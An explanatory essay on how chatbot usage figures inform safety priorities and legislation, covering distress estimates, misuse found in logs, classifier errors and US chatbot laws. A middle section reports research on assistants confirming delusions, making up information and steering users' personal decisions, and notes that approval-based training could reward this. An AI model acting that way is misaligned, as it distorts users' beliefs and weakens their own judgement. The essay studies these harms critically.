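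Even accurate exposure scores don't predict employment. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want a human, the law may require someone accountable, and lower prices may increase demand enough for an occupation to grow. This argument is correct, though OpenAI has an interest in making it. Logs also don't show whether anyone used the output. In November 2025, Claude judged that it had succeeded at 67% of tasks in chat and 49% of those in the API, so exposure scores based on usage include some failed work.

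Usage data are therefore useful for deciding which occupations to watch, but they can't show how many jobs AI will eliminate or create. Linking them to records of what people pay for would help more than making the scores more precise. In November 2026 an instalment of OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series did some of this linking with Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Such records could show whether shops are ordering fewer website repairs, but a repair that the marketing manager does with Claude never appears on Upwork.

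## How usage figures shape safety priorities and law

Usage figures also help companies and lawmakers decide which harms to prevent first. The most common uses are not always the right place to start, because a rare use can do more harm than one that millions of people rely on every day.

### Why a rare use can matter most

A rough estimate of the harm to expect from a use multiplies three numbers:

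expected harm = people who use an assistant that way × chance of harm per person × severity of the harm

As an invented example, suppose that 100 million people ask an assistant for recipes in a week, and a bad reply spoils dinner for one in 10,000 of them. In the same week, 1 million people talk to it about suicide, and a bad reply causes a death for one in 100,000 of them. The result is 10,000 spoiled dinners and 10 deaths. Anyone who thinks a death is worse than 1,000 spoiled dinners should work on the conversations about suicide first, even though 100 times as many people ask for recipes.

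Usage figures can provide only the first of the three numbers, because the other two depend on what the assistant replies and what people do afterwards.

### People in crisis on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into counts, using ChatGPT's 2025 totals of 800 million weekly users and 17.5 billion weekly messages.

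| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.75 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 8.75 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.25 million |

All three would rank near the bottom by share of messages. Even games and role-play, at 0.4% of messages, would be eight times as common as suicidal thoughts. Yet 1.2 million people a week show signs that they may be planning suicide.

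The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI says they may change substantially as its methods improve. Some people show more than one sign, so the three rows together could represent between 1.2 million and almost 3 million people. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

False positives could matter more, because they inflate the measured share of any rare use. OpenAI accepts some of them to avoid missing too many real cases. Suppose 800,000 users really show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, it will report 1.2 million people, 40% of them wrongly. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates or margin of error for the estimates.

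OpenAI has since reported more than 1 billion users. If that many people now use ChatGPT each week and the shares haven't changed, 0.15% is at least 1.5 million people. But the shares may well have changed, and OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these.

These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and a good reply may persuade someone to call a helpline. To estimate harm, we would need to know how often ChatGPT replies badly. OpenAI says it cut the rate of inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the rate itself. If each of the 1.2 million people got one reply that mattered each week, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 people a week with an inadequate one, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

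OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

Even so, the estimates are good enough to set a priority, because conversations about suicide would deserve a great deal of attention whether 400,000 or 1.2 million people had them each week. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its new models.

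### Finding abuse in the logs

A company can also find harms in its logs that it wasn't looking for. Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. It also found many accounts using the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

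When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off some of the tool's privacy protections. It keeps small groups of conversations and can trace results back to accounts, though only a few authorised employees can see those results. An employee has to investigate before Anthropic acts against an account, because a group can include conversations from people who have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. It had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so about half the variation in one measure was unrelated to the other.

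| Type of conversation | Mistake by the safety classifiers |
|---|---|
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Often flagged, probably because CVs contain personal details |
| Harmless programming questions related to security | Flagged as harmful |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game | Often flagged as harmful |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
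| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | 60% flagged |
| Role-play without limits on sensitive themes | 31% flagged |

A company that treated every flag as a real threat would count some job seekers and gamers as dangerous and miss many of the conversations it wanted to find. The comparison is also imperfect because it relies on Claude's ratings being correct. A conversation the classifiers missed may not have caused harm, because Claude may have refused the request.

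### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Some harms are too gradual to prevent with a rule against particular content. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

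Claude rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, supporting a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or making up information as severe.

| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to replace moral judgement | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
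| Severe potential to take over decisions or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, about health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, about software development | Under 1% |
| Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief or adopted it | 0.048% |
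| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The overall rates are low partly because software development makes up about 40% of the conversations. The 8% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to leave a partner. In one pattern, people asked for the exact words to send to someone they were dating and how many hours to wait, and seemed to send the messages unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

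Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs. That assumes people use the chatbot for the same mix of purposes as Claude. If none of the severe cases were about software, the rate among other conversations would be about 0.127%, so a chatbot with the same number of conversations but no software use would have about 127,000 severe cases a day. Other companies' models may also behave better or worse than Claude.

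The severity ratings are less reliable than they seem. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. But on a four-level scale, a rater who called every conversation mild would also be within one level, except when the human had chosen severe. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because most people who regret following Claude's advice won't come back and say so.

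Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. A company that relied on approval ratings to find problems would therefore miss these, and training a model to win approval could make them worse. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the mix of people who chose to send feedback may have changed.

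### Harms that a share of conversations can miss

One case of extreme misuse can matter more than a million harmless conversations. If someone tries to plan a terrorist attack in one conversation out of every 100 million, a random sample of 1 million has only about a 1% chance of including it. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio isn't useful for finding such cases even when they are in the sample, because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations. To find them, a company has to check all its traffic rather than estimate from a sample how common they are.

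People who intend harm may also disguise it. They can present a request as fiction or split it into innocent-looking questions for several companies' models, so that no model receives the whole request. Clio can describe what a person asked but can't establish why they asked it.

Other harm builds up over weeks. If a lonely person talks to an assistant every night, each conversation may look mild at worst. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't measure this. OpenAI says signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages, and it has worked on helping ChatGPT recognise dangers that only become clear over time. A monthly count of people with repeated warning signs would measure this harm better than the share of conversations that contain them.

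Usage figures can also miss what agents do, because a person may give one instruction and leave. If an agent then takes 500 actions and the 400th deletes a customer's files, a statistic based on user messages counts the whole session as one message. A classifier that reads only the instruction would miss the deletion. Anthropic's published Clio results cover individual subscribers and leave out business and API traffic, though its safety staff run Clio on some API traffic. Companies need to monitor agents' actions and their consequences as well as what people ask.

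### California's companion-chatbot law

California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. Legislators saw several usage figures while considering the bill, and some were badly misleading.

*SB 243 (Padilla)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2025 hearing, quotes an essay claiming that "the second most popular use of AI is sexual role-playing". The essay's evidence was a million ChatGPT logs. Experientia's *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* traces the claim to *Consent in Crisis*, a paper about the declining supply of data for AI. In OpenAI's study, games and role-play of every kind made up 0.4% of messages, which United Nations University calls niche.

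The million logs probably came from WildChat, where a few heavy users can distort the results. PC Gamer's *Researchers studying ChatGPT conversations surprised to find one power user* reports that 2% of the users in WildChat's fiction subset produced more than 80% of its conversations. The logs are good evidence that some people use chatbots for sexual role-play, but not that it is the second most popular use of AI.

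In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 243 (Padilla)* that Character.AI had more than 20 million users and that the average user spent around two hours a day on it, citing a statistics website. If 20 million people had averaged two hours a day, they would have spent about 7.2 billion hours on Character.AI in the first half of 2025, over 40% of the time Sensor Tower estimates people spent in all generative AI apps. The two-hour figure may be the average for people who open Character.AI on a given day, but it can't plausibly be the average for everyone who uses it in a month.

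Government Technology calls teenage use a "driving force" for the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, and cites Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. That survey can't have prompted the bill, because it came out three months after the April hearing.

Individual cases probably had more influence. Both committees' analyses describe the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, testified at multiple hearings, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office. When trade groups objected that the bill covered general assistants, the Assembly committee replied that people had formed intense attachments to ChatGPT too, and gave the example of a woman who fell in love with it.

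### The GUARD Act

The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes two senators who used figures close to Common Sense Media's 72%. Hawley said that more than 70% of American children "are now using these AI products". Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship".

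If the 72% was their source, both senators claimed more than it supports. The survey covered ages 13 to 17, and the 72% includes anyone who had used a companion even once. Common Sense Media's head of research told Klein that he wondered whether some teenagers had counted ordinary use of ChatGPT as companion use (*One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, 2025). Hawley's claim would be reasonable if he meant AI in general, but the bill bans companions.

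Murphy's claim is much further from the evidence. Only a third of the teenagers surveyed had used companions for any social purpose. ScienceAlert's *Almost 75% of American Teens Have Used AI Companions, Study Finds* reports that 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. The survey doesn't show that most teenagers use chatbots to replace friends, though some may well do so.

The bill itself doesn't rely on these numbers. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original text and the version a committee approved. Each version lists five findings about the dangers to children, and none of the findings includes a usage figure.

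As in California, bereaved families were prominent. Parents attended the bill's launch. They also watched the committee approve it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from his own office, Senator Richard Blumenthal calls the issue "a matter of life or death" and thanks the parents for their bravery.

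Usage figures would be more helpful for estimating how many people the bill affects. The original version would have required everyone with a chatbot account, about half of American adults, to prove their age. The committee's version requires this only for AI companions. Pew found that about 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship, but the bill could affect far more people because its new definition can include a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and responds when users disclose their feelings. Depending on how courts interpret that definition, it might cover ChatGPT.

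### New York's ban

A more recent state measure has the same problem. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the New York legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

That month, Common Sense Media (2026) published a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of these children, 86% used AI, and over a third of those users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is at least 29% of all children that age, which supports the claim that many children confide in AI. But the survey covered AI in general. If children resemble the people in the British survey, who mostly used general assistants for emotional purposes, a ban limited to companion apps would not affect most of this use.

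Companies have an interest in where lawmakers draw this line. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. The usage data suggest that an exemption for general assistants would be very large, though it could seem modest to lawmakers who think emotional use happens mainly on companion apps.

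### When a few deaths are enough

It was reasonable for lawmakers to act on individual cases, because even a small chance of preventing a death can justify a safeguard that takes little effort, such as showing a helpline number. Lawmakers don't need to know whether 0.05% or 0.15% of users are at risk before requiring that.

Lawmakers also couldn't have looked up the percentage, because companies hold the data. OpenAI published its estimates on October 27, 2025, after California's legislature had passed SB 243 and one day before Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. If lawmakers had to wait for reliable rates, a company could delay regulation by keeping its data private.

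Common Sense Media makes a related argument that even a small percentage of teenagers experiencing harm would be many young people. That is correct, but it doesn't show what the percentage is. Lawsuits can't show it either, and a court may reject their allegations. A death after heavy chatbot use also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

These doubts matter more when a law has significant drawbacks. A ban takes companions away from teenagers who enjoy them harmlessly or find them helpful, and enforcing it may require adults to hand over identification. Lawmakers can't judge whether a ban is worth these drawbacks from a single death or the 72% figure. They need to know how many teenagers benefit, how many come to harm, and whether those at risk would move to another product.

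Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against "moral panic" and notes that states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Many of those harms were documented through individual cases, so her argument is stronger against broad bans than against any action based on such cases.

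### Public data, independent access and mandatory reporting

OpenAI justifies releasing Signals by arguing that debate should rely on public data instead of anecdotes. Anecdotes do overrepresent dramatic cases, and better public data might have kept the claim about sexual role-play out of a legislative hearing.

But Signals can't settle the debates about chatbots and children. It leaves out users who say they are under 18, has no published category for suicidal conversations, and doesn't show how many people send the messages on each topic. Lawmakers who used it in place of individual cases would learn that relationships and personal reflection are a small share of adults' messages, but they would learn nothing about teenagers in crisis.

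The argument for giving independent researchers access to usage data is that a company shouldn't be the only one choosing the questions and checking the answers. In its Clio paper, Anthropic acknowledges that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when doing so would serve the public, because the data could reveal who their customers are. Anthropic's pilot with three outside research teams is a start, but it is voluntary and the company can end it.

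Privacy is the main objection, especially for conversations about suicide, but outside researchers wouldn't always need to read them. Sharma and colleagues published their classifiers' prompts, so an auditor could run the same prompts inside another company's systems and take away only totals. Someone would still have to compare a sample of the labels with human judgement, perhaps using donated conversations.

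Mandatory reporting wouldn't rely on a company's goodwill, but its value depends on what the company must count. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 1, 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). They must also describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the state's Office of Suicide Prevention to publish data from these reports.

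Earlier drafts of the bill would have required companies to report more useful numbers, namely how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The drafts also required independent audits, which the Assembly removed, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). Trade groups had argued that reports and audits would cost a lot without making users much safer. The Assembly's privacy committee replied that the large companies already detect such conversations and so probably already count them.

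A count of referrals could make a company that misses more users in crisis look safer. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis. One refers 900 of them to a helpline, while the other notices and refers only 300. The second will report a third as many referrals, and a reader could easily conclude that its users are in less danger. The count also doesn't show how many people use the product, or whether one person received 20 of the referrals.

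Companies could report how many users they have, how many their system flags and the system's error rates, with separate figures for minors. An independent auditor could then check a sample. Padilla's 2026 bill on children and chatbots again proposed annual independent audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Audits would cost more than a count of referrals, but they could find people whom a company's own system had missed.
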